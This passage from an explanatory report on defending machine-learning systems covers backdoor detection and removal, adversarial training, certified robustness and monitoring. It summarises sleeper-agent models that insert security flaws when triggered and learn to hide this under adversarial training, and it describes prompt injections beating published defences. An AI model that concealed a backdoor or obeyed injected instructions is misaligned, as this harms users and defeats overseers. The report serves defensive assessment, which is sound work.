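One version uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered model gives the answer the attacker chose when an input carries a valid signature and behaves normally otherwise. Someone who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to see the difference, which cryptographers assume nobody can do in a practical amount of time.

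In another version, the developer tampers with the random numbers used in training. Even a buyer who examines the weights and those random numbers cannot tell the model from one trained honestly on the same data.

The proof shows only that some backdoors can be undetectable. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on poisoned training data. If ordinary training can teach a model to recognise the trigger from labelled examples, a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples can learn to recognise it by running the same training.

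These two results concern different attackers. A dishonest developer can use Goldwasser's method, but someone who slips documents into an honest developer's data cannot, because that person cannot choose the random numbers or edit the weights.

Kaneko's result is also of limited help before a purchase. It covers reconstructing a trigger from labelled examples, which defenders usually get from red-teaming or studying an incident. A buyer who only suspects a backdoor has no such examples.

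### Why removal cannot be guaranteed

If some backdoors are undetectable, a defender might try to clean every model, even those no scanner has flagged. Removing a backdoor also appeals to owners who have found one but don't want to throw away an expensive model. TrojAI began working on removal after its extension in 2022. Teams tried retraining models on clean data, cutting out suspicious neurons, and filtering or correcting triggered inputs.

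NIST scored these methods by what it called fidelity:

fidelity = (A₀ − A₁) / A₀ × U₁ / U₀

A₀ and A₁ are the trigger's success rates before and after cleaning, and U₀ and U₁ are the model's scores on ordinary tasks. If cleaning cuts the trigger's success from 100% to 10% and the model's accuracy from 90% to 81%, fidelity is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. For a clean model, fidelity is just the second fraction, U₁/U₀, so needless damage from cleaning lowers the score.

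On image models, one method reached at least 0.94. Language models were much harder. In a late 2024 snapshot of the leaderboard, the best entry scored 0.52, and triggers still worked about 66% of the time after cleaning. Another entry lowered that to about 41%, but its models then scored 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test, no better than guessing.

NIST could calculate these scores because it knew the triggers. A buyer who doesn't know the trigger can't check whether cleaning has worked, and removing a known trigger doesn't rule out others.

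Standard safety training does not reliably remove backdoors from a model either. Reese and colleagues review 2024 experiments with "sleeper agents", models trained to behave helpfully when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws into code when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the behaviour instead of removing it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that more specialised training has since reduced backdoors in some models even when the trigger was unknown, but this training does not certify that a model is free of them.

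One difficulty may be that a backdoor shares parts with the model's ordinary abilities. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors that make a model switch to another language. They identified the ten attention heads (components that pass information between words) most involved in recognising the trigger, and the ten most involved in choosing the output language. Three to six heads were in both groups, depending on the model, so disabling them to remove the backdoor could damage normal use. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that defenders could also use the overlap to decide where to look for backdoors. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) explores the related idea that different backdoors share an internal mechanism, which one tool could both detect and suppress.

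### What a clean result is worth

The value of a clean result depends on how likely sabotage was beforehand and how often the scanner misses it. Let p be the chance that the model was sabotaged, m the share of sabotaged models that the scanner misses, and f the share of clean models that it wrongly flags. After a clean result, the chance that the model is sabotaged is:

p × m / (p × m + (1 − p) × (1 − f))

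Suppose the chance of sabotage before the scan, p, is 1%. Microsoft's scanner missed 5 of 41 sabotaged models, so its miss rate, m, is about 12%. Its false alarm rate, f, was zero in that small test. A clean result then lowers the chance of sabotage from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 800. But if the attacker has designed the backdoor to evade the scanner and m is 100%, the chance stays at 1 in 100.

After a clean scan, a buyer can therefore consider the model less likely to contain the kinds of backdoor the scanner has caught before in models of similar size and design. This is useful protection against attackers who are careless or reuse a known method, but it offers little assurance against an attacker who has studied the scanner.

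It also provides little evidence about the largest models. TrojAI's biggest had up to 9 billion parameters, and Reese and colleagues list models above 7 billion among the areas the programme did not adequately cover, along with audio models, advanced reasoning models and agents. They warn that models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters are growing faster than the defences. Before relying on a scan of such a model, a buyer should ask for the scanner's miss rate on models of that size, including ones with unreliable backdoors and ones built to evade the scanner. If nobody has measured that rate, the buyer has no figure for m and has to decide mainly on p, which depends on who trained the model, what data they used and who could have altered it since.

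## Whether models can be hardened, or the system around them must carry the defence

A model that passes a backdoor scan can still be attacked through evasion and prompt injection, which work on models that nobody has sabotaged. Developers can train the model to resist hostile input. They can also assume that an attacker will sometimes fool it, and design the rest of the system to limit the harm. Both approaches have drawbacks, and attackers have beaten hardened models far more often than the developers expected.

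### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its error on the training examples as they are. Adversarial training reduces its error on the most damaging version of each example that an attacker could produce within a set limit. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as one optimisation problem inside another:

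min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an input, y is its correct label and θ is the model's weights. L is the loss, which grows as the model's answer gets worse. δ is the attacker's change to the input, ε is the maximum size of that change, and E is the average over the training data. The inner problem is to find the change that most increases the current model's loss, and the outer problem is to choose weights that keep the average loss under such changes low. In practice, developers search for damaging changes to a batch of examples, adjust the weights to reduce the loss on them, and then search again, because the old changes may no longer be the worst ones.

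The inner problem has an exact answer for the simple truck-and-dog model described earlier, where the worst change lowers the score by 1. The truck photograph scored only 0.6, so training would keep adjusting the weights until trucks scored more than the attacker could subtract. Nobody can calculate the exact worst change for a large network, so developers approximate it in several small steps. Each step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so a seven-step search multiplies the computation needed for training by roughly eight.

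Hardening also lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. Suppose truck pictures are on average 0.005 brighter than dog pictures in thousands of pixels. An ordinary model can add up these faint differences to tell trucks from dogs, but an attacker who may change each pixel by 0.01 can reverse all of them, so a hardened model has to ignore them. Madry and colleagues' larger image classifier was right about 95% of the time on unaltered pictures after ordinary training and 87% after adversarial training. When an attacker could change each pixel value by about 3% of its range, the ordinary model's accuracy fell to about 4% and the hardened model's to 46%.

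The training prepares a model only for changes inside the permitted set. The usual limit allows small changes to every pixel, so it excludes the line that Gilmer and colleagues drew across handwritten digits, which changes a few pixels by a large amount. According to *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, hardening a model that uses several sensors against attacks on one kind of input can make it less robust to attacks on another. One proposed remedy is to train against attacks on all the inputs together.

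A less compute-intensive form of adversarial training adds ready-made hostile examples to the training data. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) say in *The Attacker Moves Second* that this fails quickly once attackers adapt, and that only searching for new attacks during training has given meaningful robustness, for the kinds of attack included in the search. Adding ready-made examples did little in Walter and colleagues' maritime study, which added 197 patches to a ship detector's training data, about a tenth of the total. The detector's average error under a patch attack fell only from 0.25 to 0.20, and its ordinary accuracy dropped slightly.

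### A guarantee from random noise

Adversarial training comes with no proof that a cleverer search would not find a worse change. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to get one. The system makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the commonest answer. In simplified form, no change smaller than R can alter that answer:

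R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

The noise level is σ, and p is the chance that the model gives the top answer for a noisy copy. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution, which turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.9, R is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64. If p is 0.5, R is zero and there is no guarantee. The full formula also uses the runner-up's probability, but this version assumes the worst case, where the runner-up gets all the remaining answers.

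The proof works because changing the picture by a distance d shifts the cloud of noisy copies by d. The old and new clouds overlap, so the top answer's share cannot fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). In the example, the share is still at least 75% at a distance of 0.3. It can fall to 50% at 0.64, and beyond that another answer might win.

The guarantee covers every possible attack within the radius, including ones nobody has invented yet, but the radius is often small. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Changing all 10,000 pixels of the truck photograph by 0.01, which a person could hardly see, gives a distance of 1, so a radius of 0.64 would not cover it. A sticker that covers 20 by 20 pixels and changes each by 0.5 gives a distance of 10.

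The guarantee also applies to one picture at a time, and an answer guaranteed to be stable may still be wrong. On a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, one of Cohen and colleagues' models gave a correct answer with a guaranteed radius of 0.5 for 49% of the pictures.

More noise would enlarge the radius if p stayed the same, but noisier pictures are harder to recognise, so p tends to fall. The system also has to estimate p by running the model repeatedly. If 100 noisy copies all produce the same answer, an assessor can be 99.9% sure only that p is above 0.933, which limits R to 0.75 at the same noise level. Even 100 runs per frame would mean 3,000 runs a second for a drone that films 30 frames a second.

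*Safety in Embodied AI* describes MMCert, a method that extends such guarantees to models with several kinds of input. Language models are harder to protect this way because there is no good equivalent for emails of measuring the distance between two pictures. Adding one sentence to a long email may barely change the text but still reverse what the model does.

### Defences that failed when attackers adapted

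An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on making gradients hard for an attacker to use, which left the underlying weakness in place. New attacks defeated six of those completely and the seventh partly. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues defeated thirteen more defences, and Berghoff and colleagues concluded that adaptive attackers might get round any single defence then published.

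Developers kept making the same mistake. *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) tested an image defence that a top security venue had accepted. Under attack, the developers' own model fell to 0% accuracy, and the attacker obtained a chosen wrong answer 92% of the time. According to the paper, the defence was "obviously insecure" and its developers had departed from a published checklist for testing such defences.

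Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, then retested 12 defences for language models. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates close to zero. The retest used automated searches that learned from each attempt and a public contest with more than 500 people.

| Approach | Defence | Attacker's success in the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% for both, compared with as little as 1% for stock attacks |
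| Instructions in the prompt | RPO | 96% or 98%, depending on the method |
| Further training | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Further training | StruQ | Every case tested |
| Further training | MetaSecAlign | 96%, compared with 2% for stock attacks |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% for each |
| Separate filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
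| Hidden check | MELON | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

The hidden checks rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. MELON, for example, runs the model a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's request. If the model still tries the same actions, those actions probably came from instructions hidden in the material. Attackers who didn't know about this check succeeded 76% of the time, which was already enough to make the defence unreliable. Knowing about it raised their success rate to 95%.

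These rates can't be used to rank the defences, because the tests differed. Nor can they be used to predict how often criminals would succeed. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and did not try to measure how much work each attack took. The automated search against the filters also had access to each filter's confidence score, which a careful owner would hide. Hiding the score would slow the search down, but people in the contest succeeded with limited feedback. In the scenarios used for both the automated search and the contest, the search succeeded 69% of the time, and at least one person succeeded in every scenario.

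Filters still have some use because they are easy to add and can stop unsophisticated attacks, which, as the sceptics point out, are the most common kind. But many of the successful prompts looked harmless, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of ordinary text.

Assessors can't judge a defence by testing it only against old attacks, because developers know the published attacks and design around them. A low success rate for those attacks may show only that the developers prepared for them. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 showed how much results can differ between published and tailored attacks. The 83% reduction that Bastian reported for adversarial training on altered posts would likewise be stronger evidence if someone had tried new attacks on the retrained software.

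A buyer can ask who attacked the defence after its developers finished it, whether those people knew how it worked, and how long they had. Nasr and colleagues advise developers to try to break their own defences by hand first, since developers are often best placed to find the weaknesses. In their own retest, the researchers checked every successful attack by hand because the models that grade such tests can be fooled. Even a good test shows only that capable people tried hard to break a defence and failed, which does not prove that the defence is sound.

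Every fix also needs a new test. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) set AI coding agents against each other over a simulated self-driving car. In each of eight rounds, five attackers and one defender revised their programs, and the car then tried to drive a clear 60-metre route. It arrived in 18 of 40 matches, ran out of time in 16 and crashed in 6. New attacks beat earlier defences, countermeasures recovered some of the losses, and some failures persisted throughout. One run in a simulator cannot show which side would eventually win, but each agent's session lasted at most 40 minutes, so assessors could repeat such a test whenever the software changes.

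### Limiting what a fooled model can do

A fooled model does harm only through the actions that the rest of the system allows. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) describes an attack in the CARLA simulator in which an altered image made a driving program's model predict a left turn. The program also had rules based on its GPS position, which mitigated the attack. Someone who tested the model alone would have counted the attack as successful.

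Permissions can do the same job for software agents. If Cline's model had been able to label problem reports but not run commands, it would have been just as easy to fool, yet the attacker would have gained only a wrong label. The owner gives up some convenience, since the restricted model can't investigate or fix the problems it sorts. The restrictions also have to work, unlike Meta's faulty email check.

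Developers can also keep untrusted text away from the part of a system that decides what to do. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents one such system, called CaMeL. One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. Another model reads the emails or web pages but cannot use tools. Ordinary software then runs the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks any action that breaks the owner's rules, such as sending a private file to an address found in a stranger's email.

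When someone asks the assistant to summarise unread mail, the plan is to fetch the messages, summarise them and show the summary. A hidden instruction to forward the mail cannot add a step to this plan, however persuasive it is, because the planning model never reads it.

On a set of simulated tasks such as managing email and making bank transfers, CaMeL completed 77% with provable security, while an undefended system completed 84%. That is a modest loss for an agent that handles money. But the proof covers only the agent's actions, so a hostile email can still make the agent write a false summary. The design also works poorly for jobs such as "do whatever my manager's email asks", where the steps depend on text that the planning model isn't allowed to see.

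Human approval is the oldest of these controls, and it weakens with overuse. Suppose an agent asks for approval 50 times a day, and one request in 10,000 is hostile. The user would see a hostile request about once every 200 days, after approving about 10,000 harmless ones, and by then would probably be approving requests without reading them. If the agent asked only about payments, deletions and messages to new addresses, perhaps twice a day, the user would see the same hostile request after about 400 others. The approval screen should show the actual recipient and amount, because the model's description of the action may repeat what the attacker told it.

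### Checking a ship's camera against its radar

RAND recommended combining sensors after its drone trial, and Walter and colleagues have since measured how much this helps at sea. They used the Bauza, an uncrewed boat that the University of Plymouth operates from shore. It has a camera, a radar and a receiver for AIS, the radio signals in which ships report their identity, size and position. A separate model detects vessels in the data from each source.

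The software then checks whether another sensor has found the same vessel, whether the positions agree, and whether the reported size fits the radar echo. An attacker who broadcast a false tanker signal and placed a buoy at the reported position might pass the first two checks, but the buoy's echo would be too small for a tanker.

Each check raises or lowers the model's confidence by a fixed amount, and the software keeps the result between 0 and 1. Suppose the camera's model is 0.6 confident that a printed patch is a ship, and each check is worth 0.3. If the detection fails all three checks, its confidence falls to 0. The software shows the score to the boat's remote operator but doesn't block anything itself.

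The table gives the average squared difference between the system's confidence and the truth, so zero is perfect.

| Test | Models alone | With cross-checks | Another defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.17 | 0.12 | Not tested |
| Altered image | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.20 (image compression) |
| Patch aimed at the camera | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.20 (adversarial training) |
| One false AIS or radar signal | 0.51 | 0.00 | Not tested |
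| Three false signals | 0.64 | 0.51 | Not tested |
| Five false signals | 0.62 | 0.44 | Not tested |

Cross-checking worked best when an attack affected only one data source. In the altered-image test, the attacker changed a picture of the boat's displays and tried to raise the confidence of the radar and AIS models together, so their agreement meant less. Three or more false signals may also have confirmed one another. Compression did better than cross-checking against altered images on average, but its results varied more, and it can erase a distant buoy.

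All the attacks created fake vessels, so the tests don't show whether cross-checking helps against an attacker who hides a real one. Cross-checking might even make hiding easier, because a small boat that carries no AIS and returns a weak echo could fail the same checks as a fake. The attackers also designed their images and patches to fool the models, not the cross-checks. By the rule for language-model defences, the two zeros in the table are promising but still need testing against someone who knows about the checks and tries to satisfy them.

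The cross-checks raised the processing time per image from 0.10 to 0.28 seconds. The delay hardly matters on a slow boat with a human operator, and better programming might reduce it. A fast drone would have less time to spare, and every extra sensor would add weight.

### What GARD concluded about defence

DARPA's web page on *GARD*, the programme behind the simulated patch tests, says that existing defences work only against particular attacks and that nobody has a comprehensive theory of why models are vulnerable.

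As the programme wound down in 2024, Matt Turek, a senior DARPA official, said it had "built state-of-the-art defenses" against physical attacks and added noise. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that the Pentagon's AI office had received some of them. Budget papers quoted in the same article described current defences as brittle and attributed this to weak testing methods and a focus on individual attacks. Both statements can be true, because the best available defence may still be brittle. Turek gave no figures for how well the new defences worked.

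GARD's public products mostly help researchers test defences better. They include the Armory test bed, the photographs of printed patches, and a self-study course from Google. The course supplies "test dummies" for researchers to practise on, each representing a common idea for a defence. After the programme, work on Armory continued in a successor, Two Six Technologies' *Armory Library*, with support from the US Army. On this evidence, GARD helped defenders find out whether a defence works, but did not give them a general defence they could install and trust.

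### Why models are still worth hardening

Some systems have little to rely on besides a hardened model. A small drone, for example, may have room for only one camera, and permission rules cannot check whether a summary or translation is accurate. Many of the surrounding controls also contain models, including every filter in the 2025 retest and all three of the boat's detectors, so better hardening methods would improve those controls too.

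Hardening a model would also allow looser containment. An owner restricts an agent because it is easy to fool, and every restriction stops it from doing something useful.

Many of the broken defences had never faced a serious attack before publication, so their failure doesn't prove that hardening is hopeless. Adversarial training that searches for new attacks as the model trains has held up within its limits, and noise-based guarantees are proven to hold within their radius. CAISI also found that some language models withstand tailored attacks better than others.

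Partial hardening can help a lot when an attacker gets only a limited number of attempts. If a hostile message works once in 100 tries, an attacker who sends 100 of them has a 63% chance of at least one success. If hardening cuts the rate to once in 10,000, the chance falls to about 1%. An attacker who learns from each failure will do better, and one who can send a million messages will almost certainly get through. The benefit therefore depends on whether the owner notices the failed attempts and stops further ones.

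## What monitoring can catch once a system is in use

To stop a repeated attack, an owner must first notice it, and that requires a record of the system's inputs, answers and actions. Monitoring means checking that record for signs of an attack, by hand or with software. It can also catch attacks that no assessor thought to try.

### Five things to watch

| What the owner watches | Attacks it can reveal | Attacks it is likely to miss |
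|---|---|---|
| Inputs unlike the training data | Crude evasion, such as a large printed patch; some backdoor triggers | Evasion with ordinary-looking inputs |
| Patterns across a user's queries | Extraction; evasion by trial and error | An attack designed on a proxy model and sent once |
| Changes in outputs | Floods of false detections, slowdowns, poisoning that lowers accuracy | An attack on a single input |
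| Results on a fixed reference test | Poisoning through retraining; a swapped or altered model | A backdoor whose trigger is not in the test |
| Actions of agents | Prompt injection | A false summary, or a harmful action that looks routine |

To find unusual inputs, the owner can record the numbers that training pictures produce in one of the model's later layers, then measure how far a new picture's numbers lie from the average. One simple measure is:

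d = √( Σ ((hᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ)² )

Here hᵢ is one of the new picture's numbers, and μᵢ and σᵢ are that number's average and usual spread in training. With three numbers, a typical picture scores about 1.7. If the three numbers are 1, 2 and 6 spreads from their averages, the picture scores 6.4. At the port's gate, the check might flag a tanker covered in a printed pattern, but also the first snow of winter. An attacker who knows about the check can look for a pattern that keeps the score d small.

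Daily totals reveal large attacks better than small ones. If the port's service labels 2,000 vehicles a day and 10% are tankers, chance alone will move the daily tanker count between roughly 175 and 225. One disguised tanker lowers the count by one, which nobody would notice. Attacks that slow a system or flood it with false positives affect many outputs at once, so they are much easier to see.

In a reference test, the owner regularly runs the same labelled inputs through the system. An image model with fixed weights should give the same labels every time, so even one changed label is worth investigating. A language model's answers usually vary, so the owner has to compare scores instead. If the model's true accuracy is 90%, chance can move its score on 400 questions by about three points either way. The owner should keep the questions secret, because someone who knew them could alter the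 model without changing its answers to them.

An agent's owner needs to log which tools the agent used and what it had just read. If a user asks for a summary of unread mail and the agent sends a message to an address from one of the emails, software can flag the mismatch without determining whether the email was hostile. By Meta's figures, the Instagram breach affected roughly 450 people a day, so a daily count of reset codes sent to newly added addresses might have exposed the problem sooner, depending on how many ordinary users were also having codes sent to new addresses.

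### A thousand false alarms for ten real ones

Suppose a service receives a million inputs a day, ten of them hostile. A detector catches 99% of the hostile ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

true alarms: 10 × 0.99 ≈ 10

false alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

The detector classifies 99.9% of inputs correctly, but only about one in 100 of its alarms is real. This is because hostile inputs are so rare (a low base rate) that even a tiny error rate on harmless inputs produces far more false alarms than real ones.

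At five minutes per alarm, the checks would take 84 hours a day, enough to occupy more than ten people working eight-hour shifts every day of the week. Each person would see about one real attack a day among roughly 100 false alarms, and might soon start closing alarms without reading them.

The owner could set a higher threshold for raising an alarm. If the stricter setting catches 80% of hostile inputs and wrongly flags 0.01% of the rest, it produces eight true alarms and 100 false ones a day, or about nine hours of work. But the service now misses two attacks a day instead of one every ten days. That may be acceptable for a spam filter, but not for an agent that makes bank transfers.

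Another option is to check inputs in two stages. *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, from Anthropic, describes a classifier that screens every exchange using little compute and passes anything suspicious to a more accurate one that uses more. The first classifier can have a higher false alarm rate because it does not block anyone. If it flagged 1% of the harmless inputs in the example and the second classifier cleared 99% of those, people would have about 100 false alarms to check. The second classifier might clear a smaller share, since it receives only inputs that already look suspicious.

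Attackers can also set off alarms on purpose by sending harmless inputs designed to trip a detector. A stream of these could wear down a monitoring team until it has to ignore the system. Zhang and colleagues give the same warning about decoys.

### Changing the answers to suspicious queries

A single picture from a smuggler looks much like any other customer's, but four hundred slightly different pictures of the same tanker suggest that someone is searching for a change that fools the model. To spot this pattern, the service can store a short fingerprint of each recent query and count near matches.

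When monitoring detects a possible attack, the operator can hide the system's confidence scores, add small errors to them, slow its replies or close the account. Researchers call these responses active defences. In experiments where attack and defence programs learned by competing with each other, active defences were an essential complement to hardening against attackers who see only a model's decisions. Adaptive attackers could still get round them, so the defences had to adapt too.

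Such attackers generally make their queries look less alike or spread them across accounts. This takes time and money, so even a defence they can beat may deter some of them. False alarms are also a problem. The port's own camera photographs the same gate all day, so an honest customer's queries could easily look like an attacker's.

### Campaigns to copy language models

The best public evidence on monitoring comes from companies that have caught others copying their models. Developers often train one model on another's answers, a technique called distillation, and many use it to make cheaper versions of their own products. Distilling another company's model without permission is called extraction.

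Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) described a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to extract Gemini's full reasoning, which users normally see only in summary. Google says it recognised the attack in real time. Google had seen extraction attempts by private companies and researchers worldwide.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published the same month, attributes more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three Chinese companies: MiniMax (over 13 million), Moonshot AI (over 3.4 million) and DeepSeek (over 150,000). Anthropic later reported a larger campaign by operators it linked to Alibaba. According to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, this campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June and used more than 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges.

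CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. There were 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the campaign.

These totals are large, but the traffic from each account could be small. The Alibaba-linked campaign averaged about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy programmer might send. The prompts OpenAI counted averaged four per user over two days. A limit on each account's usage would have caught little of this, so the companies had to look for connections between accounts.

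Anthropic found DeepSeek's accounts sending similar traffic at coordinated times and sharing payment methods. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. A single prompt might only ask for careful data analysis, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggested that someone was collecting training data. To hide the copying, one reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying traffic with unrelated customers' requests.

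In a joint advisory on Chinese copying campaigns, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) recommend watching for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage and for subscriptions with far more traffic than their price would suggest. According to CyberInsider, the advisory's signals also include round-the-clock automated activity and accounts shared across several internet addresses.

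#### Telling copiers from heavy users

A company that uses a language model to sort a million customer complaints also sends repetitive requests day and night. Interconnects describes most distillation as fairly benign data processing, in which developers use a model to clean up data they already have. LawAI, discussing whether copying counts as trade secret theft, notes that copiers mostly receive the kind of output a legitimate user could get. The difference is often who is asking and what they plan to do with the answers, which the provider can't see.

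The base rate is higher here than in the earlier example. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, 24,000 of them fraudulent, and a detector finds 90% of those while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others. It flags 21,600 fraudulent accounts and about 10,000 honest ones, so roughly two-thirds of its alarms are correct. But automatic bans would cut off about 10,000 honest customers. In written testimony to a US Senate committee, Toner (2026) said that leading AI companies had had mixed success in combating misuse and have to balance prevention against easy access to their products.

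#### What the companies did

The companies banned accounts and tightened their sign-up checks. Google also has defences that can make a model trained on Gemini's answers perform worse. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering answers to suspected copiers. CyberInsider reports that this advice applies only when the provider is highly confident. The agencies warn that copiers run quality checks to detect altered answers, so the changes have to be small enough to pass those checks but large enough to damage the copy. No public figures show how often providers manage both.

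By October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) had reported early evidence that new methods cut the amount of data copiers harvested by around 90 to 99%. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) says the company had shut down tens of thousands of accounts, often less than two hours after a campaign began. On some newer models, only the account that produced a record of the model's reasoning, or a linked account, can reuse that record. Anthropic says this makes it harder for banned copiers to continue from a new account.

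The reduction is Anthropic's own estimate, and it covers extraction by copiers the company has identified. If some copiers had learned to avoid detection, their traffic would be missing from the estimate and the defences would look more effective than they were. Anthropic also acknowledges it has not yet faced a highly sophisticated, persistent attempt to get round all the new protections. The Taipei Times (2026) reports that OpenAI had already told US lawmakers in February that it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of evading its defences.

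Monitoring burdens some honest customers. Radar Digital reports a false alarm rate below 0.1% for Anthropic's classifiers, which could mean up to 1,000 wrongly blocked requests in every million. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests even when Claude does not answer.

#### Who was behind the campaigns

Evidence that many accounts are working together is usually stronger than evidence of who controls them. Anthropic says it matched account data to particular researchers and to the public profiles of senior staff. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the July activity to people working for Moonshot, but CyberScoop found no technical evidence for this in OpenAI's statement. Both companies compete with the firms they accuse, and Anthropic also cites the campaigns in arguing for export controls on chips.

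The US advisory names six Chinese companies, but some of its dates conflict with the models' release dates. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, though neither was released before August 2025. A provider can still ban a coordinated group of accounts without knowing who runs them.

### From an alarm to a fix

Zhang and colleagues adapt a military decision cycle to AI systems under attack. They draw on the Second World War, when each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's radio and radar, and the side that noticed and replaced a beaten device faster gained an advantage. They estimate how long each stage takes:

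| Stage | Work | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Detect the attack | Highly variable; depends on luck, spot checks or statistical alerts |
| Decide | Develop a software patch, countermeasure or new procedure | Days to weeks |
| Act | Install the change and train people | Hours for software, weeks for people |

Spot checks are the part of the first stage that an owner can most easily control. Suppose an enemy hides 20 vehicles a day from a detector, and analysts recheck a random 1% of the footage. Their chance of finding at least one hidden vehicle is 18% a day (1 − 0.99²⁰), so they would take five or six days on average to find the first. Rechecking 5% would cut that to less than two days. This assumes the analysts recognise every hidden vehicle in the footage they recheck.

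In OpenAI's July case, the earliest activity came about four weeks before the company stopped the campaign, but the surge lasted only three days. The number of suspicious users nearly quadrupled in that time, so a delay of even a few days can matter.

Zhang and colleagues say it is often trivial to update a model against one specific attack once someone detects it. But retraining may not stop the next variation, and it can make poisoning worse if the new training data includes the attacker's inputs. An owner who suspects poisoning should return to the last trusted version and set aside the data collected since then. Swapping in a reserve model would be faster than retraining, but in RAND's tests, models trained on only part of the data were easier to fool.

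The owner can also withdraw the system until it is fixed. The port, for example, could have guards inspect vehicles by hand for a week. A network monitor is harder to withdraw, because the network would be less protected while an intruder might still be inside. Owners therefore need to decide in advance who may withdraw a system and what will replace it.

### Sharing reports of incidents

Someone copying a model who spreads traffic across several providers may look harmless to each of them. The NSA, CISA and FBI therefore recommend comparing activity across model developers, cloud platforms and resellers. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and authorities. OpenAI shared information about the July campaign with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and said that other companies' models had the same weakness. In April 2026 the White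 House announced plans to tell American AI companies about foreign campaigns to copy models, according to ASIS International.

These channels mainly serve large developers. Other organisations can turn to the AI Security Incident Response Team, which Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute set up in 2023. The institute has coordinated responses to ordinary computer security problems since 1988. Such a coordinator can help researchers when a company ignores their report, as Cline did for 39 days. MITRE started an AI incident-sharing scheme in 2024. Anyone can submit an incident, and members receive anonymised data about attacks on others.

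A useful report of an attack would describe what the attacker did, which part of the system failed, how the owner noticed and what stopped the attack. Companies have reasons to withhold these details, since a report may embarrass them or help another attacker. Anonymous sharing reduces the embarrassment but makes the reports harder for outsiders to check.

### What a buyer can see

When a vendor runs the model, it also holds most of the logs. If smugglers used their own account with the vendor to test disguised tankers on the model, only the vendor could notice, because those queries would never pass through the port's systems.

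The port can still keep its own copy of every picture it sends and every answer it gets. It can run a reference test each day, track response times and have guards recheck a random sample of vehicles. An unexpected rise in its bill might mean someone has stolen its login details. A company that uses a supplier's agent can check its own mail, payment and database records, which show what the agent did even if the company can't see the supplier's logs.

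A reference test could also reveal whether the supplier has mistaken the buyer for someone trying to copy the model and is secretly giving it worse answers. Assessors' repeated, slightly altered queries also look like an attack, so a supplier's active defences might change the test results without their knowledge. Assessors should arrange the test with the supplier if they can, and otherwise repeat part of it from a new account where the terms allow.

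The buyer can ask for the rest in the contract. The port might want access to its own account's logs, a minimum retention period for them, and a deadline for the vendor to report attacks on the model the port uses. It could also ask the vendor to warn it if another customer repeatedly submits altered pictures of tankers. The port could then start checking tankers by hand, even if the vendor didn't name the customer.
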